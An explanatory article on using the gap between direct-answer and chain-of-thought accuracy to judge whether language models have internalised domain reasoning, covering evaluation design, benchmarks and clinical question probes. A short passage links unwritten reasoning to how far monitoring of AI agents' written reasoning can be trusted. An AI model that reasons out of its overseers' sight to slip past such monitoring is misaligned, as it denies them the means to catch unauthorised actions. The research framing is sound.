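# Direct answers versus chain-of-thought as a test of internalised domain reasoning in language models

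## What the comparison measures and why it is made

People now ask large language models questions that call for expert judgement, in medicine, law, finance and other fields. In direct inference, the model gives its answer without first writing any reasoning, for example "B" or "the contract is void". With chain-of-thought, it writes out intermediate steps and then the answer. Researchers often run the same questions both ways and compare the accuracies. The chain-of-thought gain, or gap, is accuracy with chain-of-thought minus accuracy with direct answers, in percentage points. The comparison is common. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found 1,218 instances of it in 110 papers from three conferences held in 2024.

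Researchers mostly use the gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores to decide whether written reasoning is worth having. If a model trained for medicine scores about as well without written reasoning as with it, some researchers also take this as a sign of internalised reasoning, meaning inference that the model carries out in its internal computation without writing the steps.

### Why written steps help

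A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same loop produces chain-of-thought. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a request for reasoning in the prompt (the text that the user supplies) leads the model to open with something like "Let's break down the problem", and that next-word prediction then produces the steps that follow.

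Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of layers. Each pass through the stack produces one token. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so in one pass a transformer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate this limit for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. For the largest, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), the longest sequence of simple operations behind a single token is at most 11,662. This limit is large, but it barely changes with the length of the text and does not rise for harder questions.

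A model can get around the limit by writing out its working. If it produces 200 tokens of working before its answer, it has made 200 passes through its layers instead of one. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes these tokens as links that carry information from each pass to the next. For example, a model working out 17 × 24 can write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", then refer back to both results when it adds them. A model that answers directly must finish the whole calculation, or recall the result, before it writes the first digit of 408.

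Theory also supports this, since a standard transformer that answers immediately provably cannot solve some quite simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected, once the networks are large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that how much written steps help depends on their number. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, the transformer gains the ability, under standard assumptions, to recognise every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory could check. Far fewer steps help only slightly. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T written steps suffice for any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

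Proofs of this kind concern what some transformer could compute, not what a particular trained model does, so he and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small transformers to compute the combined effect of a long sequence of reorderings, a task in which every step depends on the last. The models solved every length tested with a written chain, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The models were therefore using the content of the steps, at least on problems like these.

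Models differ in how much computation they can do before producing a token. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model sends its input through some of its layers repeatedly, so that part of its reasoning never appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that building a larger model would have a similar effect. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model with solving problems in fewer written steps.

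### From prompting technique to built-in mode

Researchers knew that written steps mattered before anyone prompted models for them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% when its training included the intermediate steps and 5.2% when it did not. This method required training the model on worked solutions, which are expensive to collect.

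Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that prompting alone can get a model to write out its working before it answers. At the time, prompts usually gave a model a few sample questions with their answers, followed by the real question. Wei and colleagues added the working to each sample answer. In one sample, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Instead of giving only the answer, 11, the new sample first worked out that two cans make six balls and that five and six make eleven. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the samples gave only answers, but when they included working it wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9. With eight samples that included working, the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google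 model with 540 billion parameters, rose from about 18% to about 57%.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested two other explanations for the gains. The extra tokens might simply have given the model more computing time, so one variant had it write a row of dots before answering. The reasoning might only have helped the model recall relevant knowledge, so another variant moved it to after the answer. Neither variant did much better than direct answers. Small models prompted to reason step by step wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters.

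A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the samples and only added the words "Let's think step by step" after the question. This raised one OpenAI model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. On a test of everyday common sense, the same words lowered its score from 68.8% to 64.6%. The arithmetic gains help explain how the idea of a model that "depends on prompting" took hold, since the model evidently already had the ability and five words were enough to bring it out.

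Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that the training data of modern models is rich in step-by-step solutions, so models write in that style whether or not the user requests it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, and much of the field then adopted reasoning modes, built-in settings in which a model writes a long reasoning trace before its reply. Some models let the user switch this mode off, but Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) observed in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that, by November 2026, the flagship models of three leading developers reasoned by default and rejected requests to run with reasoning off.

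### How a model becomes specialised

A specialised model is usually a general model, called its base model, that has been trained further on one field. The content of that further training matters here because it affects both what the model knows and how it tends to reply.

The most direct method is continued pretraining, in which the developer continues next-token prediction on the field's own texts. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PMC-LLaMA, whose developers trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on five passes through 4.9 million biomedical articles. A model can learn a great deal of medicine this way without practising any exam questions.

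Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of a task paired with the desired replies. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on several sets of medical questions, and the developers of PIXIU, a finance model, used 136,000 examples of financial tasks. The desired reply is often very short. In *Domaino1s*, Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025) criticise popular approaches in fields such as finance and law for giving users brief answers without explaining them.

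Chu and colleagues instead fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They had GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, write solutions to about 2,000 stock-market questions and about 2,000 legal ones. The stock solutions followed ten prescribed steps, including valuation, investor sentiment and risks, and the legal solutions followed four. Before training, they deleted the step labels so that the finished model would organise its own reasoning.

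Models trained only on short answers still seem able to write useful reasoning. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), researchers trained specialist models in fields including chemistry and physics on questions and answers alone, then had them write reasoning traces and trained other models on those traces. These other models improved in the specialists' fields.

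The aim of all this training can be called domain alignment, which is how well a model fits a field's knowledge, conventions and ways of reasoning. A model with good domain alignment in tax law would know the rates, cite statutes in the proper form, and move from rule to facts to conclusion as a tax lawyer does. In most writing about AI, "alignment" instead means whether a system's aims and conduct agree with human values or intentions. A model can have either kind of alignment without the other, so one with excellent domain alignment in toxicology could still be willing to help a poisoner.

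### The usual reading of the gap

Suppose a hospital tests a specialised medical model and a general model on the same medical questions.

| Model | Direct answers | With chain-of-thought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| General | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The usual interpretation is that the specialised model's training must have internalised the reasoning of medicine, because the model loses little when it cannot write its reasoning out. The general model loses more, which is taken to mean that it depends on being prompted to reason. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) similarly suggest in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* that a medical model "may have internalized domain reasoning patterns".

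This reading is appealing because, if written steps give a model extra computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results, a model that does nearly as well without them must be getting its answers another way. Thousands of medical cases in training seem an obvious source. Similarly, an experienced doctor can recognise a condition at a glance, while a student has to work through a list of possibilities. The reading also draws on the belief that chain-of-thought beats direct answers on nearly all reasoning problems. Sprague and colleagues attribute this belief to many readers of the research, though their own results contradict it. To someone who holds it, a model with a small gap looks like an exception, and its special training looks like the explanation.

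### Who wants to know

The comparison is of most practical interest to buyers, such as a hospital or law firm that may have to choose between a specialised model and a general one, and then decide whether to pay for written reasoning, which takes more time and computing. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, 500 tokens of reasoning and answer cost 2.5 cents and a five-token answer costs 0.025 cents, or $25,000 against $250 for a million patient records. Ariel and colleagues consider a team that can afford chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and gives it to those with the largest gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores. Chu and colleagues argue that people making financial or legal decisions may not trust an answer that comes without reasons. A firm making such decisions may therefore want written reasoning even if it adds nothing to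 the score.

Developers want to know whether their domain training worked, but a higher score alone can't tell them. A legal model, for example, may score higher because it has learned to reason like a lawyer, memorised more law, or learned the quirks of a particular exam. Chu and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy alone hardly shows whether a model has reasoned through the material or relied on shortcuts. The gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores is an attractive second measurement because it only requires running the same questions twice, with no access to the model's internals.

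Other researchers care less about medicine or law than about how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, partly for safety reasons. Companies monitor the written reasoning of AI agents to catch unintended or unauthorised actions, and *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) presents the study of unwritten reasoning as a step towards judging how far such monitoring can be trusted. Results so far vary greatly between models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a birth year that they could reach only through an intermediate person, without writing any steps. Most did little better than guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% accuracy.

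Some commercial models can answer some multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. In September 2026 Rohan Subramani gave two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 puzzles to answer with no written reasoning. In one, the model had to take the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count its letters, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30% of them. Another version added a step by describing Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it. Astra was right in 70% of 50 attempts at this version, and Sol was never right.

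## Separating the need to be asked from the need to write

In the hospital's test, the general model gained ten points from chain-of-thought. People usually take this as evidence that the model depends on being prompted to reason. That could mean that it doesn't reason unless told to, or that it needs to write its reasoning down and would do so even without being told.

A model that gains from being told to reason must also gain from writing, because the instruction works by getting the model to write out its steps. The reverse doesn't hold. Many current models don't need to be asked, because they write out their steps anyway, but they do badly if something stops them. Internalised reasoning would mean reasoning without writing out the steps, so only the need to write helps show whether a model has it.

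### Four conditions and two gaps

Separating the two needs requires more than one kind of direct answer. Suppose a 70 kg patient needs 2 mg per kg a day in two equal doses, and the question is how large each dose should be. The answer is 70 mg. An evaluator can ask a model this question in four ways.

| Condition | What the evaluator does | Can the model write reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer (F) | Begins the reply with "Each dose is" and stops the model after a few words | No |
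| Requested direct answer (R) | Adds "Give only the final answer" | Yes, against instructions |
| Free reply (U) | Gives the question and nothing else | Yes |
| Prompted chain-of-thought (C) | Adds "Let's think step by step" | Yes, as instructed |

If each letter also stands for the model's accuracy in that condition, two subtractions matter:

- **C − U** is the effect of being asked. The model is free to write in both conditions, and only the instruction differs.
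- **C − F** is the effect of writing. The model has room for its steps in one condition and none in the other.

The two are related by C − F = (C − U) + (U − F), where U − F is what the model gains from reasoning that it writes unasked. If a model answers at once without being told to, U is close to F, so subtracting either one from C gives nearly the same result.

Few current models are like that. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open-weight models the GSM8K word problems without telling them whether to show their working, and almost every reply ran past 16 tokens. When the researchers began the answer for the models and cut them off at 16 tokens, the models got only about a quarter of the problems right. The researchers also checked 20 published comparisons and found that 16 had not limited the length of the model's answer in the supposedly direct condition. The gap in those 16 papers is therefore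 C − R or C − U, and neither measures how much the model needs to write.

### Three models that an ordinary gap confuses

Here are three models with invented scores, in per cent, on the same questions.

| Model | F | R | U | C | Being asked (C − U) | Writing (C − F) | Ordinary gap (C − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes unasked | 40 | 76 | 79 | 80 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Answers briefly | 76 | 76 | 77 | 80 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
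| Writes when told | 40 | 40 | 42 | 80 | 38 | 40 | 40 |

The model that writes unasked already works through its steps by default, so telling it to do so raises its accuracy by only one point. When told to give only the answer, it still writes out its working on nine questions in ten. If it gets 80% of those right, as with chain-of-thought, and 40% of the rest, as when it is forced to answer directly, then R = 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. Preventing it from writing any working halves its accuracy from 80% to 40%.

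The model that answers in a few tokens scores 76% however it is prompted. It is the only one of the three that might have internalised the reasoning. The model that writes out its reasoning when told to resembles the ones Kojima and colleagues studied in 2022. It answers immediately by default, and a short instruction doubles its score.

An evaluator who runs only the requested and chain-of-thought conditions gets scores of 76 and 80 for both of the top two models, and can't tell that one of them is writing out its reasoning. Using the free reply instead doesn't help, because the effect of being asked is small for both. The effect of writing does distinguish them, since it is 40 points for the model that writes unasked and 4 for the other. But it is also 40 points for the model that has to be told to write, so both effects are needed to identify all three models.

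If a hospital cut every reply off after one letter to save money, the score of the model that writes out its reasoning without being asked would fall by 36 points, while the score of the model that answers briefly would not change.

A similar confusion has already arisen with a real model. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, it scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones. Anyone who saw only the 2.7-point gain would conclude that the model hardly needs written steps. But when asked for the answer alone, it wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the problems. A second language model, acting as a judge, read 80 of its long replies to mathematics questions and found a reasoning step in every one. The 16-point gain is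 still much smaller than the invented model's 40, so Qwen4-Max can evidently do quite a lot without writing, though less than a reader would infer from the 2.7-point gain.

### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Asking a model to think step by step matters less than it used to. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that doing so modestly improved average performance in models without built-in reasoning, but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer. Some researchers go further and describe models as having "intrinsic" or "internalized" reasoning. Their evidence is often good, but it tends to show that models don't need to be asked to reason, which leaves open whether they need to write the reasoning out.

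An early example is Wang and Zhou's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024), which dealt mainly with models that had only been pretrained. Such models usually answer immediately. Greedy decoding, a common default, picks the most likely token at every step. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate reply from each of the ten most likely first tokens and continued each one greedily. In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60. The reply that started from the tenth most likely token set out a calculation and reached the correct answer, $64.

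They also needed to choose among the ten replies without knowing the right answer. For each token of the final answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely, then averaged the differences. A high average means that the model was confident. The average was 0.029 for the greedy answer of $60 and 0.994 for the answer of $64, which followed written reasoning. In the first 100 GSM8K problems, the reply with the highest average contained written reasoning 88% of the time.

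PaLM-2 Large scored 34.8% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, 63.2% when Wang and Zhou picked the most confident of ten replies, and 75.1% when they used a step-by-step prompt instead. A version of the model with further training on instructions, including many worked solutions, scored 67.8%. The pretrained model could therefore reason without being asked to. But the improvement came from replies with written steps, and on the glasses problem the same model went wrong without them. Wang and Zhou's selection method got the model to write out its steps unasked, and further training had much the same effect, but neither result shows that the model could do without writing them.

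Wang and Zhou found that correct reasoning appeared without being asked for mainly when a problem took one or two steps. In a task that involved tracking a coin through rounds of possible flips, their method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two rounds, but only from 48% to 55% with four.

In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) tested 72 small models and found that an instruction to reason step by step barely helped the recent ones. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% without the instruction and 92.2% with it, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.5% and 85.3%. The researchers attribute this to chain-of-thought habits "already internalized during pretraining".

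They base this on the models' replies. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model must find the total. Qwen2.5-7B wrote "break it down step by step", then worked out the blue, the white and the sum before giving 3. The researchers call this prompt "Direct I/O", but it contains only the question, so the model can reply in any form. "Internalized" here means that the model has learned to write out steps without being told to. This use of the word is reasonable, but it is nearly the opposite of what people mean when they say that a medical model has internalised clinical reasoning. The learned behaviour is also easy to damage. After pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters to reduce the computation it needs, a version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.9% on the bare question and 60.3% with the instruction.

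The same paper contains a small test of the need to write, although the researchers ran it to see how well small models follow instructions. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, human graders marked 81 of Llama-3.1-8B's replies correct. When the prompt asked for only the final number, without any explanation, 18 were correct. Llama did not follow this instruction in 54 replies, of which 17 were correct, and followed it in the other 46, of which one was correct.

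One in 46 is a rough figure, and those 46 problems may not be typical, since the model may have complied mostly on a particular kind of problem. Still, the model gains less than two points from being asked to write out its reasoning, and it seems to lose nearly all its accuracy when it doesn't write. It looks very much like the hypothetical model that writes unasked. The study supports the claim that recent small models don't need to be asked, but its limited evidence on whether they need to write suggests that they do.

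*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* is closer to the hospital's comparison because it tests a specialised model alongside general ones. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K when it replied freely and 86.1% when the researchers began its reply with "Let's think step by step", a gain of 2.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, gained 14.1 points, from 67.3% to 81.4%. The hospital's test also found a smaller gap for the specialist than for the generalist.

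But Mathstral was already writing out its reasoning without being asked. In one problem, someone spills a litre from 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, then adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The task is to find how much water is in the mixture. Given only the problem, Mathstral worked through the quantities one by one and arrived at 15 litres. Llama answered "16 liters" first and then calculated. It reached 15 partway through, but kept going and ended by repeating 16. The researchers chose this problem to show the contrast, and they note that Llama also sometimes writes good solutions unprompted.

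Mathstral doesn't need to be asked to write out its reasoning, whereas Llama often does, at least in this set-up. Both models could always write before answering, so the experiment doesn't show whether Mathstral could answer correctly without doing so. The gains also don't separate specialist from generalist models, because Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers class as general-purpose, gained 2.3 points from the instruction, the same as Mathstral.

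Another reason for caution about the effect of being asked is that it varies between studies. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gained 14.1 points from the instruction in this study and 1.8 in the one by Srivastava and colleagues. That discrepancy is larger than the difference between Mathstral and Llama. Most of it comes from the free replies, which scored 67.3% in this study and 83.5% in the other. Those replies were given without the instruction, so differences in its wording can't explain the gap. The cause is presumably how each team presented the problems or marked the answers.

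### From a small gap to internalised reasoning

To get from a small gap to the conclusion that a model has internalised its field's reasoning, one needs four premises:

1. The questions need reasoning.
2. The direct condition kept the model from writing any.
3. The chain-of-thought condition drew out the best the model can do.
4. Nothing except inference inside the model explains its direct score.

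If all four are true, the model must be doing the reasoning without writing it down. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own check.

When choosing questions, an evaluator has to check that they need reasoning. If a question asks only for a fact, writing out steps doesn't help, and the gap will be small for any model that knows the fact. Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its GSM8K score when it had to give only the answer. Srivastava and colleagues found no such loss on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 93 on the easier set and 82 on the harder one with or without written steps. The researchers think the science questions rely more on recalling facts. It would be odd to conclude instead that Llama has internalised scientific reasoning but not primary-school arithmetic.

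Whether the direct condition excludes written reasoning depends on how the evaluator sets it up. A model that can reply freely may still write out its reasoning, and models often do so even when asked for only the answer, as Qwen4-Max did. Evaluators should at least check how long the direct replies were. The Mathstral and small-model results aren't evidence of internalised reasoning, because both compare one set of written solutions with another.

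The gap can also come out small because the chain-of-thought score is too low, which is worth checking when building that condition. Evaluators often show the model worked examples from the benchmark before the real question. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with such examples, compared with 83.8% when it replied freely. An evaluator who treated the free replies as direct answers would calculate a gap of −9.6 points and might conclude that Mathstral reasons better without writing, even though it was writing in both conditions. The researchers suspect that imitating the examples' style and format distracted the model from the problem. The same kind of examples raised Llama's score from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%, so one chain-of-thought prompt can affect two models in opposite ways.

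Sometimes the written reasoning is bad. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models puzzles from nine collections. Each puzzle shows a few inputs with their outputs, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Direct answers beat chain-of-thought by 5.1 points on average. When the two stages were tested separately, the models were worse at working out a rule than at applying one they had been given, so the written reasoning often started from a wrong rule.

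The length of the reasoning also reduced accuracy somewhat. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Placing the reasoning before the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer, improved the scores, but not to the level of direct answers.

These were general models, and most of the puzzles were unlike anything in their training data. Their direct answers were right only about 30% of the time. A model that has mastered very little can evidently still show a gap of zero or less, so the gap can't be interpreted without the two scores it is calculated from.

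The remaining premise, that only internal inference explains the direct score, is the hardest to establish. A model can answer a difficult question correctly without writing anything or reasoning internally. The question may have been in its training data, the model may have learned that the longest option is usually correct, or it may have guessed, which gives 25% accuracy on average on four-option questions. Training on written reasoning may also change how a model behaves when an evaluator tests it directly. Ruling out these explanations takes separate experiments, since they can all produce the same direct score.

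Models do seem to make inferences without writing them down, and they may do so even while they are writing. In MiniSCAN, one of Zheng and colleagues' collections, models translate into an artificial language. They both worked out the rules and applied them correctly on only 5.3% of the items, yet they got 16.7% right with chain-of-thought. In many cases the written rule was wrong but the answer was correct. The researchers think the models were also picking up the pattern without words, much as they do when they answer directly. If so, a chain-of-thought score already includes some unwritten inference, and C − F measures only what writing adds to it.

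Even if a model passes all these checks, its medical or legal training may not be the reason. The base model may already have been able to answer the questions without writing out its reasoning, so an evaluator has to test it on the same questions under the same conditions before attributing the result to the training.

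## Choosing questions: how much reasoning they need and how much can be done unwritten

A question that asks only for a fact, such as which gene regulates the mineralisation of dentine (the hard tissue under tooth enamel), tends to produce a small gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores, however well or badly the model reasons. If a test consists mostly of such questions, an evaluator can't learn anything about reasoning from a small gap.

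At the other extreme, some problems have so many dependent steps that no standard transformer can solve them in one pass. A large gap between direct and chain-of-thought accuracy is unavoidable on these problems, however good the training was. The useful questions lie between the two extremes, and finding them takes some knowledge of both.

### Where written steps have helped

To find out which kinds of question benefit from chain-of-thought, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answers. Gains averaged 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects through a series of changes), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. They do not count this as a win for chain-of-thought, since it also uses more computing.

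They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and checked that the direct replies gave the answer early. Gains from chain-of-thought reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Common sense and reading comprehension, including questions from the American law school admission test, showed little or no gain. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. Chain-of-thought helped mostly with carrying out a calculation, and less with planning one.

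Few questions in a medical or legal exam involve an equals sign, so one would expect almost any model of that period to show only a small gap between direct and chain-of-thought accuracy on a typical exam. The gap can be small even if the model had no special training in the domain.

Later work suggests that written steps can help with recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. On 1,000 short factual questions, about 90% of which needed only one fact, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% with reasoning off and 27.9% with it on. On a second set, made from simple templates, its score rose from 45.7% to 56.9%. Scores rose no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

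One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers then gave the model the facts from that reasoning, minus the statement that gave the answer away, and it answered correctly with reasoning off. The model had stored the name but needed related facts in writing before it could recall it.

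The line between recall and inference isn't always clear either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of a Manchester music club where the band Oasis played early on. A model might recall the club directly, or it might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous club there in the 1990s, and that it hosted new bands. Models also don't always make good use of writing when they try to remember something. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding an instruction to think step by step raised one reasoning model's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia, but lowered three models' accuracy in mathematics.

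A specialised model can also have a small gap between its direct and chain-of-thought scores because it recalls facts more easily. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helped recall least in the models that were already best at answering without it. Similarly, a medical model that has seen the same facts thousands of times may recall them immediately, while a general model has to write out some reasoning first. The medical model would then have the smaller gap even though neither model had inferred anything.

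### Sorting questions into recall and inference

In law, stating the time limit for suing over a broken contract takes recall, while working out whether a particular claim is too late takes inference from when the breach happened and when the claimant discovered it. An evaluator can sort a whole benchmark into these two kinds of question and calculate the gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores separately for each.

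*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu et al., 2025) sorts the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks into knowledge questions and reasoning questions. One knowledge question asks which element causes a type of poisoning in livestock. One reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, with narrow pupils, and the question asks for the best treatment. To answer it, one must recognise that these signs together suggest pesticide poisoning, and then recall the antidote.

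The researchers trained a small language model on questions already labelled as testing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning, then used it to label the rest. Only 32.8% of the questions were classed as mainly reasoning. Models did consistently worse on the reasoning questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning questions.

The labels are rougher than a figure like 32.8% suggests. The classifier matched the existing labels on 81% of 100 held-out questions, a medical expert on 79%, and a formula using only word count on 72%. The "needs reasoning" label therefore largely reflects question length. Thapa and colleagues describe their training labels as expert annotations, but according to *MedXpertQA* (2025), which introduced those questions, GPT-4o assigned them. Reviewers who checked 490 of the text questions found 28 with the wrong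 label.

Sorting questions with a language model is still an easy first step. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, includes a prompt that tells a model to act as an experienced doctor and mark each question "Understanding" or "Reasoning". But whether a question requires inference also depends on the model answering it, which these labels don't take into account. A model that has read about many poisoned farm workers may recall the antidote directly when a question mentions narrow pupils and wheezing.

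### Pairing each question with a test of its facts

A model can fail a question because it reasoned badly or because it lacked a fact, and sorting the questions can't show which. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) separated the two causes by testing the model's knowledge of the facts on its own. Each question gives a premise, such as a trial result or a patient's notes, and a statement. The model has to decide whether the statement follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither.

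The researchers wrote ten questions for each of four kinds of clinical reasoning. With every question came two probes to be judged true or false. One probe stated the relevant fact and applied it properly, and the other got it wrong. Six models answered everything ten times, both directly and with chain-of-thought. Averaging their published scores over the six models gives these results, in per cent:

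| What the model had to judge | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Gap | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a treatment caused a result | 40.3 | 52.0 | 11.7 | 93 |
| Whether drug, dose and patient go together | 3.8 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 96 |
| Whether the evidence supports a diagnosis | 24.8 | 23.5 | −1.3 | 93 |
| How serious a risk is | 9.3 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 86 |

The models judged about 92% of the probes correctly but failed most of the main questions. Jullien and colleagues report an average of 25% on the main questions, though the scores they list for each task average 20% for direct answers and 23% with chain-of-thought. The gap is only about three points, but these models clearly hadn't internalised clinical reasoning, because they had the facts and couldn't use them with or without chain-of-thought.

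However, errors in the answer key may explain some of this failure. Random guessing among three options would score 33%, so a model that scores 4% must be consistently choosing an answer that the key marks wrong. In one example, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with a cream, with no untreated group for comparison, and the model has to judge the statement that the cream speeds up healing. The template for these questions gives "contradiction" as the right label, but the researchers treat "neutral" as correct in their discussion. Neutral makes more sense, since the claim is unproven rather than false.

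The probes are also easier than the questions, because they have only two options and spell out the reasoning. Three of the six models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reason by default, so they may have reasoned before giving their direct answers. The other three averaged 14.3% when answering directly and 18.8% with chain-of-thought.

The method is sound, and one of the questions about drugs and doses is worth working through. A 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 25. The statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys long-term.

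This is an inference question, because no single fact settles it. One has to know that patients with an eGFR below 30 shouldn't take metformin, since it can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Then one has to notice that 25 is below 30 and conclude that the patient shouldn't expect the promised benefits, so the answer key gives "contradiction". One of the models' replies followed these steps. Another stated that metformin is common in diabetes but not known for protecting kidneys, and answered "neutral". It never mentioned the danger, although the models reliably identified it in the probe.

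The true probe in this case says that the dose is unsafe because the patient's kidneys are severely impaired, so it has already connected the patient to the rule. An evaluator who wants to test the fact alone could ask instead, "Below what eGFR should patients not take metformin?" That is a recall question. Together with the original question, it separates four outcomes:

| Fact | Direct answer | With chain-of-thought | Likely explanation |
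|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | Any | Missing knowledge, so leave the question out |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't make the inference |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model needs to write the inference out |
| Right | Right | Right | The model may make the inference unwritten |

The second and fourth outcomes both give a gap of zero. Even the fourth isn't conclusive, because the model could have learned to object whenever a question mentions both metformin and kidneys. A second version of the question, with the same prescription but healthy kidneys, would show whether it had. Leaked questions and shortcuts in the answer options need separate tests.

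### Problems that don't fit in one pass

A model may know every relevant fact and still fail a question because it takes too many steps to answer. Suppose five farmers each own a field, pairs of them swap fields in one deal after another, and a court wants to know who owns which field at the end. Which fields change hands in each deal depends on the earlier deals. A model that answers directly has to work through the whole series in one pass through its layers, and it will fail if the series is long enough, however much property law it knows.

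*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves the main theorem on what transformers can solve without writing out their reasoning. It applies to transformers that have the same number of layers however long the question is, and that round every intermediate number to a fixed number of bits. Such a transformer can't solve the farmers' problem if it answers immediately, because it can then solve only problems that a network of simple logic gates could solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the question's length.

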